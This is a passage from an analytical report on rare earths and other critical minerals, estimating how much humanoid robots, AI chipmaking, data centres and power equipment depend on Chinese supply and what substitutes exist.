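In 2026, Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calculated the rare earth content of a humanoid robot from published estimates of 2 to 4.5 kg of NdFeB magnet per robot. Robots with high gear ratios are at the lower end of that range, and those with large motors and little gearing are at the upper end.

Alden next had to choose a magnet grade, which indicates how much heat the magnet can withstand. Robot makers do not disclose the grades they use, so Alden inferred them from a range of motors that Kollmorgen makes for robot joints. The windings in these motors can reach 155 °C, and the magnets stay somewhat cooler. H-grade magnets are rated to 120 °C and SH-grade magnets to 150 °C, so Alden assumed an even mix of the two.

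According to a 2022 report from the US Department of Energy, a kilogram of H-grade magnet contains 28 grams of dysprosium and 272 grams of NdPr, and a kilogram of SH-grade contains 42 and 258 grams. The report says grain-boundary diffusion, which puts dysprosium only where it is needed, often cuts the amount by half or more. Alden therefore halved the average dysprosium content of the two grades and replaced the missing weight with NdPr. This gives 17.5 grams of dysprosium and 282.5 grams of NdPr per kilogram of magnet, or 35–79 grams of dysprosium and 0.57–1.3 kg of NdPr per robot.

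The dysprosium estimate is much less certain than the NdPr estimate:

| Magnet per robot | Grade | Dysprosium saved by diffusion | Dysprosium | NdPr | Heavy rare earth supply used by 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | H | Half | 28 g | 0.57 kg | 6% |
| 3.25 kg | H and SH | Half | 57 g | 0.92 kg | 12% |
| 3.25 kg | H and SH | None | 114 g | 0.86 kg | 24% |
| 4.5 kg | SH | None | 189 g | 1.16 kg | 40% |

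Dysprosium varies almost sevenfold between the first row and the last, while NdPr only doubles, almost entirely because the robot contains more magnet. Alden estimates that moving the average grade up or down by one step would change the heavy rare earth content by up to 50%. The calculation includes only the metal in finished magnets. Manufacturers have to buy more because they grind away part of each block, although they can recycle much of the waste.

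The dysprosium in a humanoid robot costs little compared with the robot, even outside China. At November 2026 prices, 57 grams cost about $13 in China and $277 elsewhere, while McKinsey estimates that a humanoid's parts cost $30,000 to $150,000. Robot makers could easily pay the higher price if they could get the material.

### From today's output to ten billion robots

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports counts of 19,100 and just over 22,000 from two research firms, and of more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that includes only Chinese companies. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). The head of another Chinese industry body claimed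 more than 40,000 for China alone, or 97% of the world total (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

Even 40,000 humanoids would need only about 130 tonnes of magnets, less than China exports on an average day in a normal month. Industrial robots are a larger market, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025 and 5 million in operation, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). If each newly installed robot contained 5 kg of magnets, an illustrative figure, they would need 3,000 tonnes, a tenth of what electric cars used that year.

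The next table applies Alden's central estimate to larger numbers of humanoids. Terbium does the same job as dysprosium with less material, so Alden counts each kilogram of terbium as 2.5 kg of dysprosium. On that basis, the 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium and 800 tonnes of terbium sold in 2024 are equivalent to 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium. NdPr sales were about 87,000 tonnes.

| Humanoids built per year | NdPr needed | Share of 2024 NdPr sales | Share of 2024 heavy rare earth supply |
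|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (about the 2026 rate on IDC's count) | 46 tonnes | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 1.4 million (Goldman Sachs base case for 2035) | 1,300 tonnes | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 million (Bank of America Institute, 2035) | 9,200 tonnes | 11% | 12% |
| 100 million (illustration) | 92,000 tonnes | 106% | 121% |
| 1 billion (average for the 2030s implied by Elon Musk's forecast) | 920,000 tonnes | 11 times | 12 times |

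The Goldman Sachs figure may be out of date. China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (2026), which promotes a rare earth company, puts the bank's latest forecast at about 6.5 million a year. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese shipments for 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000. At the growth rate IDC measured, output would pass 10 million a year in a little over three years, but few industries keep growing that fast once they are large.

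The 21 million electric cars sold in 2025 contained about 30,100 tonnes of NdFeB magnets. Car motors run hotter than robot joints and need more dysprosium per kilogram of magnet, so those cars used as much heavy rare earth as 26 million humanoids would. Supplying 10 million humanoids a year would therefore require a large but not unprecedented expansion of magnet production.

Musk has made a much larger forecast of ten billion humanoids by 2040. Adamas Intelligence calculates in *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* that they would use 186 times the world's annual magnet production, and that magnet factories would need 93 times their present capacity. The firm's head gave S&P Global (2026) a lower figure of "more than 100 times". Alden's estimates fit the lower figure, since ten billion robots at 0.92 kg each would need 106 times the NdPr the world bought in 2024.

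The price of NdPr oxide doubled between July 2025 and February 2026. Chris Berry, a metals consultant, told S&P Global that this was a sign that users were aggressively seeking supply, and S&P Global's article links the increase to preparations for robot production. Humanoid robots used so little NdPr at the time that most of the increase must have come from other buyers, or from companies stockpiling for robots they had not yet built.

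### Which rare earths would run out first

If China cut off supplies, heavy rare earths would run out first, because hardly anyone else refines them. If refineries outside China supplied 1% of the 2024 total, as one estimate of China's share implies, they would provide 47 tonnes a year. That is enough for about 800,000 humanoids, but only if no other industry, including car makers and arms manufacturers, used any.

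NdPr would last much longer. Alden adds up the 2025 output of Lynas and MP Materials to get about 7,800 tonnes refined outside China, enough for 8.5 million humanoids at 0.92 kg each (Alden rounds to 0.9 kg and gets 8.7 million). This total is probably low because it leaves out smaller producers. The IEA estimates that about 15% of magnet rare earths were refined outside China in 2025, which would be about 13,000 tonnes of NdPr if the market was as large as in 2024. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce about 16,000 tonnes of NdPr a year, so refining is the tighter limit.

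Magnet-making capacity outside China is tighter still. Even if all the NdPr sold in 2024 had gone into magnets, the 6% of sintered magnets made outside China would have weighed about 18,000 tonnes. That would be enough for at most 5.7 million humanoids, and existing customers already use those magnets. A country cut off from China would need new magnet plants as well as new refineries.

If robot production grew very fast, light rare earths could instead become the main constraint, even for a country that could buy from China. At 100 million humanoids a year, robots alone would need more NdPr than the world bought in 2024. China would face the same shortage, and its robot and car makers would compete for magnets that might otherwise be exported.

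Alden argues that a robot boom would shift demand towards light rare earths, which other countries already refine, and away from the heavy ones China monopolises. Robots do rely less on heavy rare earths than electric cars, which use about 31% of the heavy rare earth supply but only 9% of the supply of neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr), the light rare earths used in magnets. But on Alden's central estimate, 10 million robots would still take a slightly larger share of heavy rare earth supply than of NdPr. Light rare earths would become the tighter constraint only if manufacturers also used less dysprosium, a heavy rare earth. They can remove nearly all the dysprosium from a magnet, but an NdFeB magnet always needs neodymium.

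### Tesla's wait for magnets in 2025

Tesla was one of the first robot makers to run into China's licensing rules. On 22 April 2025, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, Musk told investors that they had affected production of the Optimus robot because its arm actuators use permanent magnets (Adamas Intelligence, *Musk on rare earth export restrictions*, 2025). China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military users, and Tesla was waiting for a licence.

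Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) predicted delays of weeks, while a Shanghai export lawyer cited in McKenna's *Elon Musk says Tesla will have 'thousands' of Optimus robots* (2025) expected licences for shipments to the United States to take at least six months. Tesla was held up by the need for permission to import magnets rather than by a shortage of them. It would need only about 16 tonnes for 5,000 robots, and China exported 1,200 tonnes even in its lowest month that year.

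China's commerce ministry confirmed in early June that it had approved some rare earth exports, without identifying the countries or industries (Tam, 2025, *China approves some exports of rare earths ahead of US talks*). Days later, after the London trade talks, the Chinese magnet maker JL Mag said it had received licences to ship magnets and motor rotors to customers in regions including the United States (The Standard, *China rare earths magnets maker says it has received export licences*). The restriction on magnets for American robots therefore eased within about two months. It is unclear whether Tesla received its own licence or who supplied its magnets.

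On the next earnings call, in July, Musk no longer cited magnets as a problem. In April he had promised thousands of Optimus robots by the end of the year, but in July he described a new design, with prototypes due at the end of 2025 and production starting in 2026 (AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). A year later, he was still warning that every component was new and that Optimus had no existing supply chain, and Tesla had dropped the reference to mass production from its results presentation (The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*).

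Tesla's redesign of Optimus and its trouble making new parts delayed the robot longer than the magnet licences did. The case shows that China can quickly stop a robot maker's magnet supply. It provides little evidence about the effects of a long cut-off, because Tesla was still building small numbers of robots and the governments reached a deal before Tesla had to change its motors.

### Buying finished joints instead

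A robot maker without magnets could order complete joints from China, just as car makers considered importing whole motors. China is now restricting this option. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require export licences for items related to legged robots from 29 December, citing their use in reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026)). The rules also cover software and integrated joints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). Small consumer humanoids fall below the weight limit, which is between 65 and 80 kg.

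American rules discourage the same purchases. For new advanced robots assembled in the United States, American parts must make up over 65% of the total value in 2028 and over 75% in 2029, KrASIA reports. Since actuators account for at least 40% of parts costs, a robot whose actuators were all Chinese would not qualify. Chinese magnets would barely affect the percentage because they are cheap. The two sets of rules therefore push American companies to make their own actuators while leaving them dependent on imported magnets.

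European companies have a similar problem. The German manufacturer Schaeffler has agreed to supply Humanoid, a London robot company, with at least a million joint actuators by 2031. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* points out that an actuator assembled in Germany still contains a magnet refined in China.

### What could replace the magnets

| Option | Rare earths saved | Main drawback | Maturity in 2026 |
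|---|---|---|---|
| Higher gear ratios | About half of all magnet material | Expensive gearboxes and less responsive joints | Already common in Western humanoids |
| NdFeB magnets with little or no heavy rare earth | Half to all of the dysprosium | The motor must run cooler | Commercial, including in cars |
| Ferrite magnets | All, where they fit | Motors about 30% heavier, and larger | Mature magnets, but robot joints need new designs |
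| Magnet-free motors | All | More heat and battery drain | Mature in cars and factories, poorly suited to robot joints |
| Iron nitride magnets | All | Weak resistance to demagnetisation | Early production |

Higher gear ratios are the quickest way to save magnets, because many robots already use them. Western humanoids tend to have harmonic drives, compact gearboxes that use a flexible toothed ring to reduce speed by a large factor. Chinese companies can buy cheap magnets, so many use bigger motors with little gearing and save money on precision gearboxes. Moving from the top of Alden's range to the bottom would cut magnet use from 4.5 to 2 kg per robot.

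Robots with high gear ratios give way less easily when they bump into something, because the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. The gearbox also makes up 30–50% of an actuator's cost, and therefore roughly 12–30% of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

Alden argues that precision gearboxes are not a bottleneck for Western robot makers, but McKinsey lists harmonic drives, a type of precision gearbox, among the components most likely to run short, because few companies make them and new production lines take a long time to qualify. Both can be right, since existing factories can supply enough gearboxes for the small number of robots made today, but a company that wanted to make millions might solve its magnet shortage and then run short of gears. Cycloidal drives would help ease that shortage because more factories already make them for other industries.

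Manufacturers can also keep NdFeB magnets but remove the heavy rare earths. Finer crystal grains improve resistance to demagnetisation without dysprosium, and Honda and Daido Steel announced a hybrid-car motor with such magnets in 2016. The April 2025 licensing rules do not cover these magnets, so a robot maker can avoid the licence by switching to them, though China could extend the rules to all NdFeB magnets.

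Lowering the maximum magnet temperature reduces the torque a motor can sustain. If a designer lowers it from 150 °C to 100 °C in a room at 25 °C, the motor can heat up by 75 degrees instead of 125, so it can release only about 60% as much heat. Heat rises with the square of the current, while torque is proportional to the current, so sustained torque falls to roughly the square root of 0.6, or 77% of its original value. The designer can make up the difference with better cooling, a larger motor or more frequent rests. Short bursts, such as a jump, are less affected because the motor has little time to heat up.

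Ferrite magnets consist mainly of iron oxide and are cheap and widely available. Their field is about a third as strong as that of NdFeB, but motor designers can partly compensate by using more magnet material and a different rotor shape. Alden estimates a ferrite motor must be about 30% heavier to deliver the same torque. If a 60 kg robot had 10 kg of motors, switching to ferrite would add 3 kg, not counting any reinforcement the limbs would need. Alden thinks ferrite would probably work in most joints but not in the small joints of the hands, which contain only a modest share of the robot's magnet material.

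Magnet-free motors, such as induction motors and motors with a wound rotor, create their magnetic field with current. Any robot motor uses current to hold up a load, but a magnet-free one needs extra current to maintain its field. If the two currents are equal, the heat in the windings roughly doubles. A robot that spends much of its time standing or holding things would drain its battery faster and could overheat. Adamas notes that such alternatives would also increase demand for copper.

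Motors without NdFeB magnets suit cars better than robots because cars rarely hold a static load. If car makers switched to them, more magnets would be available for robots. Each average electric car built without NdFeB magnets would save enough heavy rare earth for about 1.2 humanoids. In September 2026, Musk said that the motor in Tesla's Cybercab, a self-driving taxi, contained no rare earths and gave the same range. David Zhang, of a Shanghai vehicle engineering association, called it largely a "commercial concept" with unproven performance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Elon Musk says Tesla has a rare-earth-free motor. Should China be worried?* (2026).

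Robot makers would have trouble using magnets that car makers no longer needed, because cars and robots use different magnets and Chinese licences prohibit buyers from passing them on. However, a magnet maker outside China could use the dysprosium it had set aside for car magnets to make robot magnets instead.

Iron nitride is the least mature option. In theory its magnetism could rival that of NdFeB, and it contains only iron and nitrogen. But the compound breaks down at a few hundred degrees, so manufacturers cannot sinter it like an ordinary magnet, and the magnets made so far lose their magnetisation too easily for demanding motors. The American company Niron Magnetics has produced them on a pilot scale and began building a factory in Minnesota in 2025. The Japanese companies Proterial and Aichi Steel are also developing magnets without rare earths, according to S&P Global.

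Robot makers can combine several of these changes. A humanoid with high gear ratios and 2 kg of magnets free of dysprosium and other heavy rare earths would need about 0.6 kg of NdPr. The 7,800 tonnes of NdPr that Lynas and MP Materials refined in 2025 would be enough for 13 million such robots. If ferrite replaced four-fifths of the remaining NdFeB, the same tonnage would be enough for 65 million. A company would first have to design and test new motors, find gearbox suppliers and adapt its control software. One that already had a low-dysprosium design would therefore lose much less production in a cut-off than one that started the redesign afterwards.

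## Chips, data centres and power: which inputs could stop them

AI processors are made mostly of silicon, and chipmakers outside China buy most of their silicon wafers from Japanese, Taiwanese, German and South Korean companies. A Chinese cut-off of rare earths, gallium, germanium and graphite would therefore affect AI data centres indirectly, through the tools that make their chips, the optical links between those chips and the equipment that powers them. A shortage would stop production for some of these uses and only raise costs for others.

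### Gallium and germanium

Gallium arsenide chips amplify radio signals in phones and produce the laser light for short optical links between servers. Gallium nitride chips switch current in power supplies and waste less energy than silicon chips. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that integrated circuits account for 73% of American gallium consumption, and lasers, LEDs and other optical devices for 26%.

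Gallium arsenide wafers need far more gallium than gallium nitride ones. A gallium arsenide wafer 150 mm across and 0.675 mm thick contains about 30 grams. Manufacturers usually grow gallium nitride as a thin film on silicon, so a 200 mm wafer with a film 5 micrometres thick contains less than one gram. At the record price of April 2026, the gallium would cost about $57 for the gallium arsenide wafer and $1.50 for the gallium nitride one, not counting waste. A shortage would affect radio and laser chips long before power supplies.

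Gallium also has good substitutes in power supplies. If gallium nitride raises a power supply's efficiency from 96% to 97.5%, a data centre whose servers draw one gigawatt would need about 16 megawatts more electricity if it went back to silicon, with a smaller increase if it used silicon carbide. Gallium is harder to replace in lasers. Indium phosphide works at some infrared wavelengths, but China has required export licences for that too since February 2025.

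So far, the controls have mainly raised the price of gallium. American companies used 17.8 tonnes in 2023, 18.7 in 2024 and about 19 in 2025, while the average import price rose from $365 to $580 a kilogram. Kumar and Kotasthane, of India's Takshashila Institution, also conclude that the restrictions on gallium and germanium raised prices sharply without reducing American industrial consumption. The evidence that consumption held up is weaker for finished wafers, because American imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by an estimated 24% in 2025.

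A worldwide cut-off of Chinese gallium would be much harder to absorb than a ban on exports to one country. Producers outside China made only about 9 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, two-thirds of it in Russia. American users held 3.4 tonnes at the end of the year, enough for about two months. Recycled factory scrap would extend this supply for a while.

Making advanced logic chips takes tiny amounts of germanium. Chipmakers use germane gas to grow layers of silicon-germanium, which speed up some transistors and serve as temporary spacers in building the newest designs. Four such layers, each 10 nanometres thick and 30% germanium by atom count, would contain about 5 milligrams of germanium on a 300 mm wafer. Even if it wasted 95% of the gas, a factory making 100,000 wafers a month would need only about 10 kg of germanium a month, worth about $54,000 at October 2025 prices.

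Optical fibre uses more germanium. Fibre makers add germanium dioxide to the glass core to keep the light signal from escaping. The IEA says germanium has few substitutes in high-performance fibre. Some manufacturers use a pure silica core and add fluorine to the surrounding glass instead, mainly for undersea cables. This fibre costs more, and a data centre company would not want to wait for producers to convert their lines.

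China's exports of germanium metal fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). The European price reached $5,380 a kilogram in October 2025, almost four times the 2023 average. American fibre makers have some protection because Belgium and Canada supplied 94% of US germanium dioxide imports from 2021 to 2024. Still, Tolcin's estimates imply that total US imports of germanium metal and dioxide fell by a quarter in 2025, to 24 tonnes, a weaker result than the pace of imports in the middle of the year suggested.

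Long-distance fibre links also need amplifiers, which commonly contain a little erbium. Erbium is one of the five rare earths on China's suspended October 2025 list, so buyers would need licences for it if the suspension lapsed in January.

### Polishing slurry, magnets and tungsten

Chipmakers polish each wafer flat many times as they build up its layers. For some of these steps they use a slurry of cerium oxide, which removes silicon dioxide quickly but slows at the silicon nitride underneath, so the polishing stops at the right depth. Silica slurries can do some of the same work, though less selectively. Cerium is on neither of China's 2025 lists, and refiners outside China produce more of it than they can easily sell. Slurry makers would still have to test cerium from a new supplier, because a few oversized particles can scratch a wafer.

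Magnets are more important to the toolmakers. A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto a wafer while electric motors position the wafer to within a few nanometres. These motors need strong, stable magnets, and Sourceability's *Rare earth supply constraints tighten as new export controls pass* lists lithography tools among the uses of magnets containing dysprosium. Manufacturers build only several hundred lithography machines a year, many costing tens of millions of dollars or more, so they could afford to stock years' worth of magnets. Machines already in chip plants would need new magnets only for repairs.

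Hard disk drives, which store much of the data in large data centres, use magnets to move the arm that reads the disk. If each drive contained 15 grams of magnet, a million drives would need 15 tonnes. The drives run cool enough to use basic NdFeB magnets, which China's export controls do not cover. A wider ban could stop drive factories quickly, but data centre companies could buy flash storage instead and pay more per terabyte.

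Tungsten, by contrast, goes directly into processors and memory chips. Manufacturers deposit it from a gas, tungsten hexafluoride, to make tiny electrical contacts. Ma (2026), in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*, describes recent supply constraints as a sign of growing vulnerability. The IEA reports that tungsten prices rose sixfold between January 2025 and April 2026. Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some contacts, but chipmakers have to change their processes to use it, and China also licenses exports of some molybdenum products. A serious tungsten shortage could therefore harm AI chip production more directly than a gallium shortage.

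### The yttrium shortage

Yttrium has come closer than any other rare earth to disrupting chipmaking. Etching tools carve circuits with plasma, a reactive gas of charged particles that often contains fluorine. The plasma also attacks the chamber's walls, windows and nozzles, which can shed particles that ruin chips. Toolmakers therefore coat exposed parts with yttrium compounds. Fluorine wears quartz parts away by turning their silicon into a gas, but it reacts with yttrium oxide to form a solid fluoride that largely stays in place.

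The yttrium coatings wear out, so chip plants have to replace or recoat the parts regularly. A yttrium shortage can therefore affect existing factories, whereas a magnet shortage mainly delays new tools.

The price of yttrium oxide alone would hardly matter to chipmakers. A 0.15 mm coating on a part with half a square metre of surface contains almost 0.4 kg of it, and the job takes 0.75 kg if half the powder misses the part during spraying. That much powder costs about $7 at Chinese prices and $860 at the European price of November 2026. A chipmaker would pay the difference to keep a tool worth millions of dollars running.

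Yttrium has become harder to get. Jackson, Lampert and colleagues reported in November 2025 that one chip industry source rated the severity of the shortage "9 out of 10". Richard Thurston, who runs Great Lakes Semiconductor, expected longer production times, higher costs and less efficient equipment, but thought immediate shutdowns were unlikely. By February 2026 the price had risen 69-fold and two American suppliers were turning away some customers, according to Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026).

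王 describes two North American coating companies that paused some production. One saved its remaining material for engine makers and other large customers, and refused orders from small and foreign ones. The other stopped selling some products containing yttrium oxide once its stock ran out. Chinese deliveries to the United States then came in bursts, with about 60 tonnes in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July.

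The United States used about 300 tonnes of yttrium oxide equivalent in 2025, or 25 tonnes a month, according to *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026). The March shipment was therefore enough for roughly ten weeks. Johnston estimates that China exported 1,600 tonnes to all countries in 2025, while mines worldwide produced ore containing 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes. Foreign buyers need only a fraction of the yttrium mined, but they depend on Chinese plants to separate it from the ore. The consultancy CRU estimates that these plants hold about 99% of the world's separation capacity for heavy rare earths.

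The yttrium shortage left Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku unable to supply its Chinese customers and disrupted its plans for growth. The company had opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026, planning to buy yttrium in China, process it in Fukuoka and sell the product to Chinese users of chip tools. It may have to close the office if the shortage lasts. China's restrictions therefore reduced its own chip industry's supply of Japanese coating materials, although they gave Chinese coating makers a chance to take the business.

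吳 (2026) reports in *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* that Japanese capacitor makers are also looking for other suppliers. A server can contain thousands of ceramic capacitors, which steady the current to its processors. Manufacturers add small amounts of yttrium, dysprosium or holmium to the ceramic so it lasts longer under heat and voltage. The capacitors cost very little, but a server maker cannot ship a board without them.

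The reported stoppages were at coating companies, while the memory-chip maker Kioxia kept up production, which fits Thurston's forecast. Chip plants can use up their spare parts, clean parts more often or use aluminium oxide coatings, which wear out sooner. They can also spray a compound of yttrium and aluminium oxides, which takes about half as much yttrium for the same thickness. Each measure helps for a while but requires more maintenance or testing, and none would maintain normal output indefinitely if almost no yttrium arrived.

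American chipmakers are short of scandium too. They use it in parts for nearly every 5G phone and base station, and world output is only several tens of tonnes a year. Lampert, Chen and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Chinese licences were arriving late and that the companies had asked the US government for help. The shortage threatens phones and mobile networks more than AI processors.

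### What would remain without Chinese suppliers

Power equipment uses much more controlled material than chips do, especially graphite for batteries. The IEA estimates that if all trade in Chinese battery-grade graphite stopped, over $300 billion a year of production outside China would be at risk. Like the agency's much larger estimate for rare earths, this is the value of the production exposed to a stoppage, not a forecast of losses.

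Electric cars probably account for most of the $300 billion graphite estimate. In the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026), a halt to all Chinese exports in the battery supply chain costs electric-car factories elsewhere about $17 billion of output a month, more than half of it in the European Union. That is about $204 billion a year, or two-thirds of the graphite estimate, though the two estimates do not cover exactly the same goods. Grid storage has a smaller direct value, but a shortage of batteries could delay a solar farm or data centre worth far more than the batteries themselves.

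To find the weakest steps in the supply chain, the IEA borrowed a test from electricity grids. Engineers use "N-1" for a grid that has lost its largest component, and they check whether the rest can carry the load. The agency removed the largest exporter of energy equipment, China, and asked how much of the remaining world's demand other factories could meet:

coverage = 0.85 × capacity outside China / demand outside China

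The factor of 0.85 assumes that factories outside China run at 85% of their rated capacity. For refined minerals, the IEA used actual production instead. The essential step with the lowest coverage limits the whole chain. If a country can assemble all the batteries it needs but make only a tenth of the anodes, it can build only a tenth of the batteries once stocks run out.

| Equipment | Steps that other countries could mostly cover in 2024 | Weakest steps |
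|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Cell assembly and lithium refining | Anodes, refined graphite and materials for iron-phosphate cathodes |
| Wind turbines | Blades, towers and final assembly | Magnets and refined rare earths, both below 25% |
| Solar panels | Module assembly and inverters | Wafers, about 25% |

The results are an upper limit on what other countries could supply immediately. Many factories outside China run well below 85% of capacity and would need time to hire workers, find materials and restart lines. Some also export to China, so they would have to find new customers.

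The test also counts Chinese-owned factories abroad as available, although they might stop delivering. Chinese companies control about 85% of the solar-wafer capacity outside China and nearly 30% of the graphite capacity.

Even plants owned by non-Chinese companies may need Chinese inputs. South Korea received 40% of China's exports of spherical natural graphite in the first nine months of 2025, and Japan 16%, according to USGS's *Graphite (Natural)* (2026). Both countries make anodes, but they would lose much of their raw material if China stopped all exports. The IEA expects no major improvement in these supply chains before 2030, based on the factories that companies have already committed to build.

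### How much graphite a data centre needs

Backup batteries keep a data centre's servers running for a few minutes until generators start. Larger battery systems can supply the centre with power for hours, for example when a solar farm stops producing in the evening.

The amount of graphite follows from how much charge it can hold. In a working cell, a kilogram stores about 350 ampere-hours. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, the standard type for grid storage, deliver this at about 3.2 volts:

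350 ampere-hours × 3.2 volts = 1.12 kilowatt-hours

Each kilowatt-hour of battery storage takes about 0.9 kg of graphite. Manufacturers add a little extra so that lithium does not build up as metal on the anode, which brings the total to about 1 kg. A gigawatt-hour of storage therefore needs about 1,000 tonnes.

Countries outside China may supply roughly 45,000 to 90,000 tonnes of battery graphite a year. IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026) puts lithium-ion battery sales in 2025 at more than $150 billion. At an average of $100 a kilowatt-hour, this is about 1,500 gigawatt-hours, which would contain 1.5 million tonnes of graphite. China has 97% of the capacity for anode material, according to IEA's *Supply chain risks and industrial competitiveness*, and BOFIT puts its share of battery-grade graphite at 94%. The estimate assumes that other countries supply the remaining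 3% to 6%.

| Batteries for a one-gigawatt data centre | Storage | Graphite | Data centres that supply outside China could equip in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of backup | 0.083 GWh | 83 tonnes | 540–1,080 |
| Four hours of storage | 4 GWh | 4,000 tonnes | 11–22 |
| Sixteen hours, to run largely on solar power | 16 GWh | 16,000 tonnes | 3–6 |

The last column assumes that car makers use no graphite. They would compete for it, and the graphite in four gigawatt-hours of storage is enough for about 67,000 cars with 60 kWh batteries. Backup power is still safe, because it needs so little graphite and data centres can go back to lead-acid batteries. A country that planned to power its data centres from solar farms and batteries would have to slow down or burn more gas.

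Batteries might run short before graphite does. The IEA says more than 90% of grid storage uses LFP batteries, and China has almost all the world's capacity to make them. South Korean companies are expanding their LFP production. Sodium-ion batteries usually use hard carbon anodes instead of graphite ones, but nearly all existing and planned factories for them are also in China.

China's present rules are far from this worst case. Even if the suspended October 2025 notice on batteries took effect, utilities could import LFP storage cells without a licence, because these typically hold less than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and the notice's threshold for cells is 300. Battery factories outside China would have more trouble than companies that buy Chinese batteries.

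Higher material prices would slow the installation of battery storage much less than a physical shortage would. The IEA calculates that tripling the price of battery materials would raise the price of storage systems and electric cars by around 5%. That increase is small for a data centre company losing revenue while it waits for power.

### Gas and wind turbines

A company that could not get batteries might order gas turbines, which depend on yttrium. The gas in a modern turbine is hotter than the melting point of its metal blades. Cooling air flows through the blades, and a ceramic coating of zirconium oxide shields them. Pure zirconium oxide changes its crystal structure as it heats and cools, which makes it swell and crack. Adding about 7 to 8% yttrium oxide by weight prevents this.

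The amounts of yttrium are again small. If the hot parts of one gigawatt of gas turbines have 125 square metres of coating, 0.4 mm thick, the coating weighs about 260 kg and contains 20 kg of yttrium oxide. Allowing for powder lost in spraying, the manufacturer might buy 40 kg. That would cost $46,000 at European prices, a tiny fraction of the cost of the power station, which is over $1 billion. Even 100 gigawatts of new turbines would need only 4 tonnes.

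On these numbers, turbine makers could get through a long shortage if they could buy the yttrium outside China before anyone else. But traders, chip suppliers and jet-engine companies hold it in various forms and grades, and operators of existing turbines need more coating material at each major overhaul. The coating firms that ran out in early 2026 did so while other companies still had yttrium.

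Replacement coatings exist but perform worse. Magnesium or calcium oxide can also stabilise zirconium oxide, but Johnston notes that the resulting ceramic is generally less tough. Canada's National Research Council is retesting rare-earth-free formulas from the 1970s and 1980s, according to Advance.hr's *Stari premazi kao zamjena za kineski itrij* (2026). The coating company Oerlikon Metco already sells some products without rare earths, while American suppliers are mostly trying substitutes on less critical parts. Power turbine operators could accept lower temperatures or more frequent overhauls more easily than airlines, though they would lose some fuel efficiency and output.

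Wind power needs far more rare earth material, but only in some turbines. The IEA says the industry uses permanent magnets almost exclusively offshore, and offshore turbines made up 8% of new wind capacity in 2024. A gigawatt of offshore turbines without gearboxes needs roughly 600 tonnes of magnets, about 3% of a year's sintered magnet production outside China. Manufacturers can instead use electromagnets or add gearboxes, but the turbines are then heavier or need more maintenance. A cut-off would therefore delay offshore projects but not affect most onshore ones.

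Batteries and turbines that are already running need Chinese minerals only for spare parts and repairs. The IEA contrasts this with losing oil or gas, which would directly affect existing power stations. A mineral cut-off would therefore leave most of today's electricity supply and AI chips working, but limit how quickly a country could add more.

### How soon production would suffer

The times below assume that China stops almost all exports, including finished magnets and battery materials, to every other country. They are rough estimates based on known stocks, the shortages of 2025 and 2026, and how easily users can switch to alternatives. A ban on exports to one country would usually take longer to have an effect.

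| Input and use | China's share | Main substitute | Likely months before production suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium in chipmaking tools | About 99% of heavy rare earth separation | Aluminium oxide coatings, which wear faster | 6–12 at coating firms, longer at most chip plants |
| Gallium in radio and laser chips | 99% of primary gallium | Silicon-germanium or indium phosphide in some chips | 2–6 |
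| Gallium in power chips | 99% of primary gallium | Silicon or silicon carbide | Over 12, with higher energy losses |
| Germanium in fibre and chips | Largest producer, no reliable share | Pure-silica-core fibre; few good options in chips | 6–12 |
| Cerium in polishing slurry | No reliable separate figure | Cerium from other countries, silica slurry | Unlikely to stop |
| Magnets in chipmaking tools | 94% of sintered magnets | Stocks, then redesigned motors | 6–12 for new tools |
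| Magnets in disk drives | 94% of sintered magnets | Flash storage | 2–4 |
| Graphite in grid and backup batteries | 97% of anode capacity | Lead-acid for backup; gas power instead of long storage | 2–4 at battery factories |
| Yttrium in gas turbines | About 99% of heavy rare earth separation | Magnesium- or calcium-based coatings | 6–12 |
| Magnets in offshore wind turbines | 94% of sintered magnets | Electromagnets or gearboxes | 6–12 |

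## How fast refineries and magnet plants can be built outside China

Stockpiles last for months, but a new refinery or magnet plant can take years to make products that customers will accept, so construction time largely determines how long a cut-off could do harm. Companies outside China now refine more neodymium and praseodymium than they can easily sell outside the country, but they make few magnets and hardly any dysprosium or terbium.

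### Light rare earths

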